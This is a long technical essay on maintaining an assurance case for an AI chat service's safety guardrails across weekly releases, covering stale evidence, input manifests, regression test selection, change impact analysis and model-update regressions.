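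Under this approach, E3 takes three weeks, so if the company releases a new version every week, the red team finishes after newer versions have replaced the one it started on. E3 would always be stale evidence, meaning evidence from a version no longer in use.

An argument about the process suits a weekly pace better. The process might stay the same for a year while the company makes 50 releases, and one argument would cover them all, including those not yet written. It also encourages engineers to fix whole classes of fault. If the process had compared the schema with the routing rules, it would have stopped release 41 and any later release with the same kind of mismatch.

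But a good process does not prove that the product is good. Staff could have followed every step before release 41 and still released a faulty safeguard. CrowdStrike's faulty rule file had passed the company's own check. In writing about software safety, Habli discusses the weaknesses of relying on process quality and builds the safety argument around the product.

The company can test the process argument's claim against its release record, but this takes a long time. To support a claim that the process lets through at most 1 unsafe release in 100, the company would need about 300 safe releases in a row, or nearly six years of weekly releases under the same process. After 50 safe releases in a row, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about three unsafe releases a year. The count also leaves out unsafe releases that nobody noticed, and release 41 raised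 no error.

Engineers can get an answer sooner by adding faults on purpose. They could prepare 100 faulty releases, some with renamed labels and others with overly lenient thresholds, and count how many the process stops. This might take days instead of years, but the result applies only to the kinds of fault the engineers thought of.

Kelly's case for aircraft computers combines the two arguments. One module contains an argument, made once, that any arrangement of applications that follows certain rules is safe. Another contains the argument that the present arrangement is safe because it follows them. The chat company could argue once that any release that meets its contracts satisfies G0, and then show at each release that the contracts hold. This is probably the best choice for weekly releases, since most of the argument can be reused and the weekly part is mainly E1 and E2. It doesn't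 solve the problem of E3, because the filter's contract still depends on a three-week exercise.

### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers can change modules separately only if the contracts cover every way the parts affect each other. Kelly therefore treats independence as a claim that needs its own argument, and says the case must examine combinations of parts as well as each part alone. He uses DO-178B, an aviation software standard, to describe how programs on one computer can interfere with each other, such as by overwriting shared data or using up processor time.

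According to a European railway standard that Kelly also cites, a fault can travel along a connection that engineers built on purpose. For example, a broken computer may flood a shared data line with messages. In release 41, the classifier passed the label to the router as the engineers had intended, and the request went to the wrong model as a result.

AI safeguards can share more than a data line. Suppose the company builds the classifier and the output filter from the same language model and trains them on the same examples. Both may then do badly on the same material, such as coded slang or a language that is rare in the training data. That would contradict the assumption that the filter works as well on answers to requests the classifier missed as it does on other answers.

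In the worst case, the filter catches none of those answers. Of 100,000 serious requests, the classifier misses 5,000, the ordinary model gives dangerous answers to 250 of those, and all 250 answers reach users. That is 2.5 in 1,000, well over the limit in G0. Yet both safeguards could pass their own tests. If 5% of the filter's test cases are of the kind that the classifier misses, the filter can fail on all of them and still catch 90% overall.

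A shared schema can have the same effect even if the models differ. If the definition of "chemical weapons" leaves out the ingredients, neither the classifier nor the filter will treat a question about ingredients as dangerous.

Shared weaknesses also reduce the work that modules save. Repeating E1 is not enough after retraining the classifier, because the new classifier may miss different requests from the old one, and the filter may be weak on exactly those. Engineers therefore have to test the two together, but E1 produces too few dangerous answers for this. The classifier missed 90 of the 3,000 prompts, and the ordinary model would give dangerous answers to only four or five of those, too few to show whether the filter catches 90%. Testers could instead write a dangerous answer to each of the 90 prompts and run the filter on all of them.

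Murphy and colleagues describe a similar problem with cases that engineers build one feature at a time. The engineers must either find every interaction between features, which can become as much work as checking every version, or accept that they may have missed some. A company can make shared failures less likely by using a different model and training data for the filter, at extra cost. A shared schema is harder to avoid, because the classifier and the filter have to agree on what counts as dangerous.

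## Finding the evidence a release has made stale

The chat company's assurance case rests on three pieces of evidence: E1, a test of the classifier; E2, an integration test of the router; and E3, the red team's three-week attack on the service. Before engineers can decide what to repeat after release 41, they need to know which of the three came from software no longer in use.

### Checking versions

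Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed recording versions in the assurance case itself. Each piece of evidence gets its own version number and an input manifest, which lists the things engineers used to produce the evidence and the version of each. They write the manifest as {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}, where each a is an artefact, such as a program, a design or a data file, and each v is its version. A program can then look for stale evidence in four steps:

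1. Read the manifest of one piece of evidence.
2. For each pair (aᵢ, vᵢ), look up v, the version of that artefact now in use.
3. If v > vᵢ for any pair, flag the evidence.
4. Do the same for every other piece of evidence in the case.

Programmers have long used a tool called make to rebuild only what is out of date, and a similar method can flag the evidence that a release may have made stale. Someone should then check the flagged evidence, which may still be valid because the new version may behave exactly like the old one in the ways that matter. A flag also casts doubt on the claims that the evidence supports.

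Jaradat, Graydon and Bate illustrate the method with software that monitors the fuel level in heavy road vehicles. Engineers simplify the design by merging two of its five threads, and one engineer updates the part of the argument about what those threads do. Another part of the case uses an analysis to show that the software cannot get stuck in an endless loop. The engineer might overlook this analysis, but the program flags it because the analysis's manifest lists the old design.

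For the chat service, the manifests might look like this, with invented version numbers:

| Evidence | Input manifest | In use after release 41 |
|---|---|---|
| E1: classifier test | Schema 7, classifier 12, test prompts 5 | Schema 8, classifier 13, test prompts 5 |
| E2: router test | Schema 7, router 9 | Schema 8, router 9 |
| E3: red-team exercise | Schema 7, output filter 4 | Schema 8, output filter 4 |

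All three used schema 7, so the program flags them all. The flag on E2 is the most useful. Engineers tested the new classifier because they had just retrained it, but they didn't think of retesting the router because nobody had touched it.

Repeating E3 would not clear its flag if the schema changed every week, because the exercise takes three weeks.

Engineers can reduce the number of flags by listing components separately in the manifest. A manifest that said only "release 40" would be out of date after a week, even if the next release changed nothing the test used. But a short manifest can leave out something important, such as a threshold in a configuration file. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after a change to the model, its provider, the prompt templates or the method for ranking retrieved documents,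 and after any major update to the documents. All of these belong in the manifest too.

The condition v > vᵢ also assumes that version numbers only go up. Suppose the company tests filter 5, finds a fault after the release and goes back to filter 4. The evidence from filter 5 no longer describes the service, but the program doesn't flag it because 4 is not greater than 5. A similar problem arises when a supplier maintains several lines of its software at once, as BerriAI does with LiteLLM, because the higher version number may belong to the older code. Flagging any difference between v and vᵢ avoids both problems.

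### Indirect inputs

Some evidence is derived from other evidence. In an example from Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, engineers run a component until it wears out to measure its reliability. They use the result in a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each part can fail and what would happen if it did. That analysis then goes into a fault tree. If the fault tree's manifest lists only the failure analysis, new results from the wear test will not flag the fault tree until someone updates the failure analysis.

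The solution is to compute the closure of the manifest. The program starts with the listed inputs, adds the inputs engineers used to make them, and repeats this step until it finds no new inputs. It then checks the version of every input on the expanded list.

For example, people used schema 7 to decide the correct label for each of the chat service's test prompts. Suppose E1's manifest listed only the classifier and the prompts, and the next release changed only the schema. The direct check would find nothing wrong with E1, even though "weapons" was no longer a valid label for any prompt. The closure includes schema 7 because the prompts' own manifest lists it.

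A closure also produces more flags. Nearly everything in the chat service derives from the schema in some way, so one schema edit could flag nearly every test. Engineers who see this every week may start to dismiss the flags, like the train drivers who cancel the warning buzzer by reflex.

It is unclear how often that would happen, because Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had neither implemented nor evaluated their method. In *Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components*, Karsai presents a related tool from Vanderbilt University that stores the links between claims, designs, code and test results. When something changes, the tool shows which links are affected, and engineers can later mark them as "cleaned". The demonstration uses an underwater vehicle that has to return safely before its battery runs out. Karsai says the remaining challenges include the complexity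 of the links and managing several people's updates at the same time.

### Comparing the schemas themselves

A version number shows only that something changed. Comparing the text of schemas 7 and 8 shows that 11 of the 12 old categories are identical, "weapons" is gone, and "chemical weapons" and "other weapons" are new.

For E2, the results for the 11 unchanged labels still apply, because the router looks up labels by name and its code and rules have not changed. Engineers need to send the router only two new requests, one with each new label. Both would go to the ordinary model, revealing the fault.

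E3 may not need repeating, because the output filter is still version 4. If the two new categories together cover exactly what "weapons" covered, the same answers count as dangerous and the red team's result holds. E1 does need repeating, because the classifier has changed as well as the schema. But if the categories match, the company only has to repeat E1 and send two requests to the router, which saves three weeks of red-teaming.

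This shortcut can go wrong in several ways. For example, the new categories may not cover everything the old one did. The old "weapons" category might have included the ingredients of a nerve agent, while neither new category does. A program can show that the definitions differ, but a person has to read them to notice the gap.

The manifest may also be incomplete. E3's manifest listed the filter and the schema because the exercise was meant to measure the filter. But the red team's requests also went through the classifier, and retraining the classifier can expose weaknesses in the filter. If the manifest had included classifier 12, E3 would have stayed flagged regardless of what the schemas contained.

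Comparing text works for the router because the router treats each label separately. A guardrail that uses a language model as its judge may have the whole schema in its prompt, so editing the definition of one category could change its decisions about another category whose text is unchanged.

### Following dependencies through code

Software engineers have studied the same problem for decades, usually to avoid running thousands of tests after a small edit. Many of their methods use a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each part of a program to the parts it relies on. A tool can follow the arrows backwards from an edited part to find everything the edit might affect.

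Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, showed how to do this inside a program by analysing how data and control pass between statements. A slice contains every statement that might affect the value of a chosen variable at a chosen point in the program (*Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, 1990). In the chat service's router, an engineer could take the slice for the variable that holds the name of the chosen model. The slice would include the routing rules and the default, but probably not the code that writes the logs. If a release changed only the logging code, E2 would still apply. No algorithm can find the smallest slice in every case, so slicing tools usually include some statements that don't affect the variable.

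Regression test selection applies the idea to whole test suites. After each change, a tool reruns only the tests the change might affect. In *A Framework for Checking Regression Test Selection Tools*, Zhu, Legunsen and colleagues call a technique safe if it never skips an affected test, and precise if it selects only affected tests.

Ekstazi, a test selection tool for Java, is designed to be safe. It records which files each test uses while running, and reruns the test if any of those files change. This in effect creates an input manifest automatically, so nobody has to remember what to list.

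Ekstazi often runs more tests than it needs to, because a file can change without changing what the code does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *More Precise Regression Test Selection via Reasoning about Semantics-Modifying Changes*, read 250 revisions of five Java projects. In 155 of them, the programmers had only reformatted code or made other changes that didn't affect its behavior. The researchers then extended Ekstazi to check what had changed inside each file, much as the chat company's engineers compared the two schemas. Over 1,150 versions of 23 projects, the extended tool selected 41.7% fewer tests than the original and took 33.7% less time, with no loss of safety.

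Some of these savings depend on the program not using reflection, a feature that lets code find other code by name while it runs. A tool that only reads the source may miss such a connection. The chat service has the same kind of connection because its router matches labels by name. The router's code did not change in release 41, so a tool that tracked only code would have skipped the router's tests.

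Selection tools also have bugs. Zhu and colleagues ran Ekstazi and two other tools on about 31,000 small histories of changing programs. They looked for wrongly skipped tests, needless tests and failures caused by the tools, and found 27 bugs, with at least six in each tool. *Regression Test Selection* gives a computer-checked proof that two selection algorithms skip only tests whose results would stay the same, but programmers can still make mistakes when they turn an algorithm into a tool.

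Predictive selection gives up safety in this strict sense to save more time. Facebook trained a model on its past test results to choose which tests to run after each change. In production, the model halved the infrastructure cost of testing changes, and engineers still learned of more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes.

The second figure is much higher because a faulty change often makes several tests fail, and engineers need to see only one of those failures. E2 has one test for each label. If the model skipped the test for "chemical weapons", no other test would reveal the fault, so the 95% figure is the better guide for a safety case. At that rate, up to 1 failure in 20 would go unreported.

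The model's choices also depend on history. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026), which builds on the same approach, uses inputs that include how often programmers have modified a file and how many files the current change touches. How often a test has failed in the past can be a good predictor by itself. By most of these measures, the router's tests would have ranked low in release 41, because nobody had edited the router and its tests had always passed.

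A company can select tests for daily work and still run more before a release. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes how Alibaba does this for the software that runs its language models. When engineers change a shared component, they choose tests according to the models, number formats, hardware layouts and serving paths that the change affects. Before a production release, they run a broader set to catch unexpected interactions.

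### Retrained classifiers and updated models

Dependency tracing saves work when a change to one part of a program doesn't affect the others. An engineer who edits the fraud rule in an ordinary program can often show that the weapons rule still works as before. A neural network has no separate rules for fraud and weapons. Retraining can adjust millions of numbers, many of which affect every answer. A dependency graph shows that E1 depends on the classifier, but not which of the 3,000 test prompts the new classifier will label differently.

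Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured how much such changes can matter for a task similar to a guardrail's. They had five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023, classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic using four prompts. They treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update.

Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update and prompt, and 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Even when an update improved accuracy, at least one previously correct prediction nearly always became wrong.

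The damage was hard to predict from the kind of change. One update lowered accuracy on discussions from GitHub, a site for programmers, by about 17 percentage points, averaged across the prompts. It also raised accuracy on general news comments by about 12 points, so a company that tested only those comments would have installed it.

Retesting only the borderline cases, where the old classifier was uncertain, can miss most of the new errors. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times and measured how much the answers varied. In 63.8% of the cases that went from right to wrong, the answers did not vary at all.

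The most worrying result for a guardrail is that 90% of the new errors on the GitHub discussions were failures to flag toxic ones that the models had previously caught, although only 42.5% of the discussions were toxic. The 90% figure comes from only 74 toxic discussions, and all the models are now very old.

Upgrades between newer models seem to lose fewer correct answers, but they still lose some. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied six families of models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Losses from one version to the next gradually declined as the models matured, but moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 still lost 4.8% of the correct judgements with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

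Retraining a model for one task can also make it worse at another. *ReCatcher* (2025) tested models that write Python programs. When developers trained a model further on code in several languages, syntax errors rose by up to 12%. Merging a coding model with a general-purpose one reduced correctness by up to 18%. A classifier that has just learned to separate chemical weapons from other weapons could similarly have become worse at recognising fraud. That 11 categories are the same in schemas 7 and 8 is therefore no reason to drop them from E1.

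Ma and colleagues recommend setting a separate limit for each group of similar test examples, such as toxic comments about politics. A single limit for the whole test could hide a large loss in one group, while a rule against any new error would stop almost every update. For E1, the natural groups are the schema's categories, though each needs enough prompts to give a reliable result.

### Models without a version number

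An input manifest is useful only if there is a version to record. Many companies use a model that runs on its developer's servers, and the developer may change the model without changing its name. The manifest entry would then stay the same, and the check would miss the change.

Ma and colleagues give an example from 2023, when OpenAI replaced the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo". Accuracy on the news comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. A manifest for such a test therefore needs to list the prompt version as well as the model version.

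Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026) suggest recording the time of each test along with the model's name. They tried this on several Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change. The failure could also have been chance, since identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another.

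A recorded time shows how old the evidence is, but not whether the model has changed. The company could treat a test of a hosted model as stale after a fixed period, such as two weeks, even if nothing in the manifest appears to have changed. It could also send the model a small set of fixed prompts every day and flag the evidence if the answers shift by more than their normal variation.

The model that marks a test needs an entry too. If the red team uses a language model to decide which answers in E3 were dangerous, a change to that model may change the filter's score even though the filter is the same. The search-query study above shows how large this effect can be, since its models did the same sort of marking. Two versions of E3 marked by different models would be hard to compare.

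### Replaying saved tests

When a flagged test takes a lot of compute, engineers may be able to reuse part of it. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried this with small programs that help a model find the right place to click on a screen by having it zoom in on parts of a screenshot first. A full test takes two to four model requests per task. The researchers saved the zoomed images that an older model had chosen and showed them to a newer model, which took only one.

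This replay led to decisions at least as good as those from most methods that added a limited number of full tests. But no program in the study clearly went from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, when the model changed, so the experiment couldn't show whether replay would detect such a reversal, which is the main reason to test again.

Replay underestimated the programs mainly where the old model had zoomed in on the wrong parts of the screen. The newer model might have looked in the right place, but it could only use the saved images.

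The chat company could replay E3 in the same way, by saving every dangerous answer the red team obtained and running each new filter on them. This would take minutes instead of three weeks and show whether the new filter had stopped catching something the old one caught. However, the red team chose its attacks by looking for weaknesses in the old filter. A new filter may have weaknesses that none of the saved answers expose, and people would have to attack the new filter to find them.

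## Tracing a change through the argument

After release 41, a check of version numbers flags all three tests in the chat company's assurance case. Engineers then know which evidence to doubt, but they still have to work out which claims this affects and how to repair the case.

The main claim, G0, is that at most 1 in 1,000 serious harmful requests succeed. It rests on G1 (the classifier recognises these requests), G2 (the router sends them to the stricter model) and G3 (the output filter catches most of the dangerous answers that remain). Tests E1, E2 and E3 support these three claims.

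### Finding the damage

Kelly and McDermid divide the work into two phases. In the damage phase, engineers find out what a change may have broken. In the recovery phase, they choose a repair and rebuild the argument. A repair is also a change, so they may have to go through both phases several times.

The damage phase starts when someone notices that a change matters to the case. Operators may drift into new habits without telling anyone, so Kelly and McDermid want companies to collect operating data routinely. They cite a British defence standard that requires contractors to record and investigate any incident that may affect safety, and then correct the cause. A planned release is easier to notice, but people can still misjudge it. The policy team behind release 41 may have thought they were only tidying a list of categories.

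Engineers then mark the change on the case by drawing a cross through each requirement, piece of evidence or item of context that it directly challenges. Release 41 needs two crosses. One goes through the context "the classifier and the router both use version 7 of the policy schema". The other goes through E1, because the company has retrained the classifier.

From each cross, engineers follow the arrows in the diagram according to two rules:

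- A change to a claim or a piece of evidence casts doubt on the claims it supports, on whatever supports it, and on its fit with its context.
- A change to an item of context casts doubt on every claim that refers to it and on everything beneath those claims.

The schema is context for G1 and G2, so both claims and their tests are in doubt. G0 rests on them, so it is in doubt too. Engineers who follow the rules to the end must then go back down from G0 to G3 and E3 to check whether these still support a claim that may have changed. An edit to one category therefore puts every claim and test in the case in doubt.

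Kelly and McDermid call this approach pessimistic. The rules show where a change could have an effect, and an engineer has to decide where it really has one. For release 41, the potential and actual effects are quite different:

| Part of the case | Why the doubt reaches it | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| E1: classifier test | The classifier and the schema have changed. | The old result no longer applies, but the new classifier did well in a new test. |
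| G1: classifier | It refers to schema 7. | It still holds if the new test shows at least 95%. |
| E2: router test | It used the labels of schema 7. | It no longer supports G2. |
| G2: router | It refers to schema 7 and rests on E2. | It is false for both new labels. |
| E3: red-team exercise | It lies beneath G0. | Unknown until someone compares the old and new definitions and tests the filter on requests the new classifier misses. |
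| G3: output filter | It rests on E3. | Unknown for the same reason. |
| G0: whole service | It rests on G1, G2 and G3. | It is false. Requests about weapons succeed at five times the limit. |

Engineers can easily be wrong when they decide that a change doesn't affect part of the case. Kelly and McDermid suggest writing the reason for each such decision on the diagram. For G3, the note might read "the two new categories cover everything in the old one". If someone later finds that neither category covers the ingredients of nerve agents, they will know which decision to reopen.

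The diagram doesn't include every dependency. The red team used schema 7 to decide which answers counted as dangerous, but no arrow connects E3 to the schema. Engineers have to identify missing links like this before they start tracing, and an input manifest can supply them.

### Choosing a repair and checking its side effects

To repair a damaged argument, Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether engineers can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. They can also change the system itself. The chat company could consider all four options:

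- It could raise the limit in G0 to 5 in 1,000. The claim would then be true, but the service would be just as dangerous as before. This is reasonable only if the old limit was stricter than it needed to be.
- It could restrict release 41 to customers such as schools, whose version of the service sends every request to the stricter model.
- It could look for more evidence. This would help if E2 were merely out of date, but no test can support G2 while the router is sending requests about chemical weapons to the ordinary model.
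- It could add a routing rule for each of the two new labels.

Adding the rules is the obvious repair, but it creates version 10 of the router. E2 tested version 9, so engineers now need to test all 13 labels again, including the 11 that the schema change did not change. A typo in a new rule could break an old one.

An engineer might prefer to change the router's default so that requests whose label has no rule go to the stricter model. This would also protect the service the next time someone renames a category. But any harmless requests that the router has been sending by default will now go to the stricter model too, which refuses more readily. The extra traffic may also slow that model down. If it does, and the company has set the router to use the ordinary model whenever the stricter one takes too long, some dangerous requests will reach the ordinary model and G2 will be false again.

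After tracing the damage upwards from the evidence, engineers rebuild the argument from the top down. They start with the highest damaged claim and decide whether its wording should change. In the chat company's case, G0 and G2 can stay as they are. The context changes to schema 8, and E2 becomes a new test report on router 10.

Kelly and McDermid's reactor example shows that an argument does not always need immediate repair. The flaw in the timing analysis undermines the 2.7-second figure, but a separate test measured 2.4 seconds, so the claim of a response in under 5 seconds still has some support. The engineers could accept a weaker argument, repair it later along with other changes, or rerun the analysis with a corrected program. If the new figure were 2.9 seconds, they would change the claim about the analysis but would not need to change the 5-second claim.

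A wide margin and two independent kinds of evidence protect the reactor's case. Kelly and McDermid compare the margin to a car's crumple zone. G0 also has a margin, since the company originally calculated that only 0.35 in 1,000 requests would succeed. That margin can absorb a slightly worse classifier, but not a router that sends a whole category of requests to the wrong model. As a second kind of evidence, the company could count how many requests about weapons reach the stricter model each day. That count would have fallen to zero after release 41.

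Postponing repairs is riskier when releases are weekly. A company that saves up its repairs for a month will make about four more releases in the meantime, and each may weaken the remaining evidence.

### Automating the search

Kelly and McDermid found that tracing changes by hand was impractical for all but trivial examples. They built a tool that follows the arrows, but an engineer has to guide it along each path. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues automated more of the work in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (2017), using an algorithm called GSN-IA (GSN Impact Assessment).

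GSN-IA needs models of the system before and after the change, and a list of the parts that engineers have added, deleted or modified. It also needs the existing safety case and trace links from each element of the case to the parts of the system it is about. It marks every element "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". "Revise" means the text may need to change because it refers to something that has changed. "Recheck" means the text can stay, but the claim may no longer be true or the evidence may no longer be valid. "Reuse" means the change has not affected the element.

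The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find everything in the old system that may depend on a deleted or modified part, and everything in the new system that may depend on an added or modified part. A program called a slicer does this by following dependencies.
2. Follow the trace links from all these parts to the safety case, and list the elements they lead to for rechecking.
3. Follow the links from the deleted and modified parts alone, and mark the elements they lead to "revise".
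4. Add the direct neighbours of each "revise" element to the list for rechecking. If the element is context, add everything that inherits it.
5. From each element on the list, move up to the claims that depend on it and add those too. Repeat until there is nothing new to add.
6. Mark the listed elements "recheck", unless they already have the mark "revise". Mark everything else "reuse".

The fifth step only goes upwards, so doubt about G0 would not by itself spread down to G3 and E3. This makes GSN-IA less pessimistic than the older rules.

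Kokaly and colleagues describe the algorithm as sound, meaning that it misses no affected element. It is sound only if the trace links are complete and the slicer misses nothing. In release 41, the policy team deleted the label "weapons". If the system model records that a routing rule uses this label, the slicer finds the rule and GSN-IA marks G2 and E2 for attention. If the model leaves out that connection, GSN-IA could mark G2 "reuse" and give the engineers a false reason to trust it.

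GSN-IA only marks elements that already exist, so it also can't identify what engineers need to add to the case. For example, the label "chemical weapons" is new and may need its own claim and test.

Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021), in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases*, extended GSN-IA to systems sold in several versions. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that the extended algorithm gives the same marks as running the original on each version separately. They wanted a proof because a bug in the tool could make it miss an affected element, which could lead to an accident.

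### Reducing the number of flags

Kokaly and colleagues tested GSN-IA on a car's powered sliding door, which must not open or close while the car is moving faster than 15 km/h. In the original design, a main controller checks the speed, and a separate switch cuts the power if the car is above that speed. When the researchers removed the switch, GSN-IA marked eight elements "revise" and four "recheck".

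They then proposed six ways to make the marks more precise:

| Technique | Example | When it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Link each name in a claim separately. | A claim mentions a speed sensor and the switch. If only the switch changes, engineers revise only that name. | Someone leaves out a link. |
| Record which kinds of change matter to each link. | The door gains a third state, "stuck". A claim about what happens when it is "open" is unaffected. | The claim is about a door that is "not closed", which now includes "stuck". |
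| Use the logic of the argument. | Either of two claims is enough to support a third. If one is in doubt, the third still holds. | The argument has lost its backup, so confidence should fall. |
| Separate the wording from the truth of a claim. | Engineers rename a part. They update the claim but don't retest it. | Another component looks up the part by its old name. |
| Ignore changes that strengthen evidence. | A test used to show 90% accuracy and now shows 100%. | A better average hides a loss in one group of cases. |
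| Use the car safety standard's rules on integrity levels, which set how rigorous the evidence must be. | Engineers drop a test method. The claim may still be true, but its evidence now meets only a lower level. | The system follows a different standard. |

Kokaly and colleagues calculated that the first technique, linking individual names, reduced the work for the sliding-door change from 48 units to 28. They assumed that a revision takes twice as much work as a recheck, and counted each name in a claim separately. They illustrated the other five techniques with examples and left a large industrial trial for later.

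The technique for renamed parts would be risky in the chat service. If the label "weapons" were changed to "arms", the router would stop recognising it, even though the change looks like one of wording. Engineers would have to record in advance that the router depends on label names, and if they knew that, they might have prevented the fault in release 41 anyway.

Some evidence is so easy to renew that tracing is unnecessary. Murphy and colleagues start with the evidence and work out which claims it can still support, but if a property takes little effort to check again from scratch, they check it again. Sending 13 requests to the router takes seconds, so the company can repeat E2 at every release without asking whether the change affected it. Engineers can then spend their time on E3.

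*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a similar process for autonomous systems. After a change, the process sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, using trace links and labels that record how much effort each piece of evidence took to produce. Only invalid and uncertain claims are considered for new work.

### What engineers do in practice

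The 2021 review of safety-case maintenance by Cârlan and colleagues tabulated 26 automated approaches, 17 of which could flag elements that a change had not affected. The approaches that avoided these false alarms handled only particular kinds of change or system. Fifteen of the 26 found the elements a change touched directly but did not trace its effects through the rest of the argument.

Only two of the 26 methods could estimate the size of an effect. One of these worked only for hardware failure rates, and the other came without details of how to implement it. With most methods, the chat company can therefore learn that G0 is in doubt, but not whether the success rate has risen to 0.4 or 5 in 1,000. That difference determines whether the company can wait a week to make the repair.

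Many engineers did not use automated methods at all. De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, analysed 97 responses from people in 16 industries and 28 countries. They asked how much help tools gave when different kinds of document changed:

| What changed | Share who analysed the effects entirely by hand |
|---|---|
| Source code | 31.5% |
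| Requirements | 40.0% |
| Safety cases | 56.1% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68.1% |

Assumptions had the least support from tools. Half of those who answered a question about difficulties said poor tools were a problem in most or all of their projects. About 72% found it hard to determine a change's effect on safety in at least some projects.

De la Vara and colleagues also suspected that companies were not updating their safety cases often enough. Almost 29% of respondents said changes to other evidence had affected the safety case in few projects or none. Some of those changes may have been harmless, or may have come before anyone wrote the case, but the researchers thought neglect could also explain the result. They collected the data in 2013 and 2014, mostly through professional groups on LinkedIn, so the percentages may not describe current practice.

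In *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India who worked for one company on an industrial control system with over a million lines of code. Before committing a code change, a developer had to answer 12 questions about it, such as which documents to modify and which tests to run. Borg and colleagues concluded that a developer did about one such analysis a week, each taking one to two hours, for a total of 50 to 100 hours a year.

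That figure may be too low. The researchers reported estimates of the average time from 12 engineers, seven of whom put it at four hours or more. The estimates ranged from five minutes to two days, partly because engineers found it hard to separate the analysis from the rest of the work on a fault.

These figures can give a rough estimate of the chat company's workload. Suppose it makes 52 releases a year, each with ten changes that need analysis. At one to two hours per change, the analysis would take 520 to 1,040 hours a year, or about 30% to 60% of one full-time job. At four to six hours per change, it would take 2,080 to 3,120 hours and need one or two full-time engineers. The figures for an assurance argument could be quite different, because the control-system developers were analysing changes to code and documents.

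A large company could manage either amount, but it would have more trouble fitting 10 to 60 hours of analysis into the few days between finishing a release and deploying it.

The interviews also raise doubts about the quality of the analysis. Engineers mentioned motivation most often as a difficulty, because many did not see why the work was necessary. One senior engineer had seen newcomers "just filling in things" to move an issue along. Another engineer could not tell whether his own answers were right.

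*Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (Borg, Alégroth and Runeson, 2017) used the same 14 interviews to study how engineers looked for the effects of a change. The company had spent heavily on trace links, but only three of the engineers found them very useful, and three said they did not help. When engineers reported that a change had no effect outside the code, they relied mostly on experience. One engineer who reached that conclusion after searching the design model and related documents said, "Either there was nothing to find, or I didn't find it."

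### False alarms and missed effects

A method that flags the whole case after every change never misses an effect, but nobody will have time to check all the flags properly. A more selective method saves time but may miss an important effect.

Suppose an assurance case has 100 elements and each weekly release affects three of them. A cautious method flags 60 elements, including all three. If each takes ten minutes to check, reviewers need ten hours a week. A selective method flags about five elements but misses one in ten of the affected elements.

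The cautious method looks safer if reviewers stay alert, but tired reviewers could make it miss more real effects than the selective method. If they hurry through the 60 flags and wrongly dismiss one real effect in five, they will miss about 31 effects in a year of weekly releases. Reviewers using the selective method will miss only about 16 if they check their five flags carefully and make no mistakes. Which method misses fewer effects depends on how quickly reviewers lose concentration, which neither the survey nor the interviews measured.

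The two kinds of error also differ greatly in the harm they do. A false alarm wastes ten minutes, while the missed effect in release 41 lets ten dangerous answers a day reach users until somebody notices. For a category such as chemical weapons, where one answer could contribute to many deaths, the company should accept many false alarms to avoid one missed effect. It could accept fewer in categories where a mistake does little harm.

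A program can also reduce the number of flags without ignoring any of them. It can rerun the tests that are easy to run and clear the flags on those that pass, provided the tests cover the new version's labels and settings. Reviewers would then see only the flags that need human judgement.

Even the most cautious method can miss an effect if nobody has recorded the dependency. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) describes guardrails that stay switched on after a software update while the data they rely on moves to a field they don't read. Engineers won't find this problem by following links if no link connects the guardrail to that field.

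### Language models as analysts

A language model can read the text of a change and look for effects that nobody has recorded. Researchers have tested this on system requirements, which, like claims, are short statements that depend on one another.

*LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called ProReFiCIA. The tool gives a model the full list of requirements and a description of the change, has it select the affected requirements, and then has it recheck those it did not select. On industrial data not used to develop the tool, it found 85.7% of the affected requirements, and an engineer had to review only 3.0% of the full list. Giving the model relevant background documents as well raised these figures to 95.8% and 3.4%.

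*DRILS* (Etezadi, Darif and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that also uses a graph of the dependencies between requirements. Two copies of a model each list the requirements they think are affected, with a reason and a confidence score for each. Another model then compares the lists and makes the final selection. On three automotive systems, the tool found an average of 87.1% of the affected requirements. Of the requirements it flagged, 76.3% were actually affected, compared with just over 40% for ProReFiCIA on the same systems.

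The dependency graph improved the results, so recorded links are still useful when a language model does the reading. Asking the models for reasons, confidence scores and the exact place to make each change helped more. Together, these raised the average share of effects found from 71% to 87%. Part of the system used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

It is unclear how well these results apply to assurance cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites studies in which language models filled in templates for assurance cases and raised objections to existing ones, but it does not list change impact analysis among the tasks researchers had tried. An assurance case may be harder to analyse than a list of requirements, because an effect can depend on an assumption several levels above the claim.

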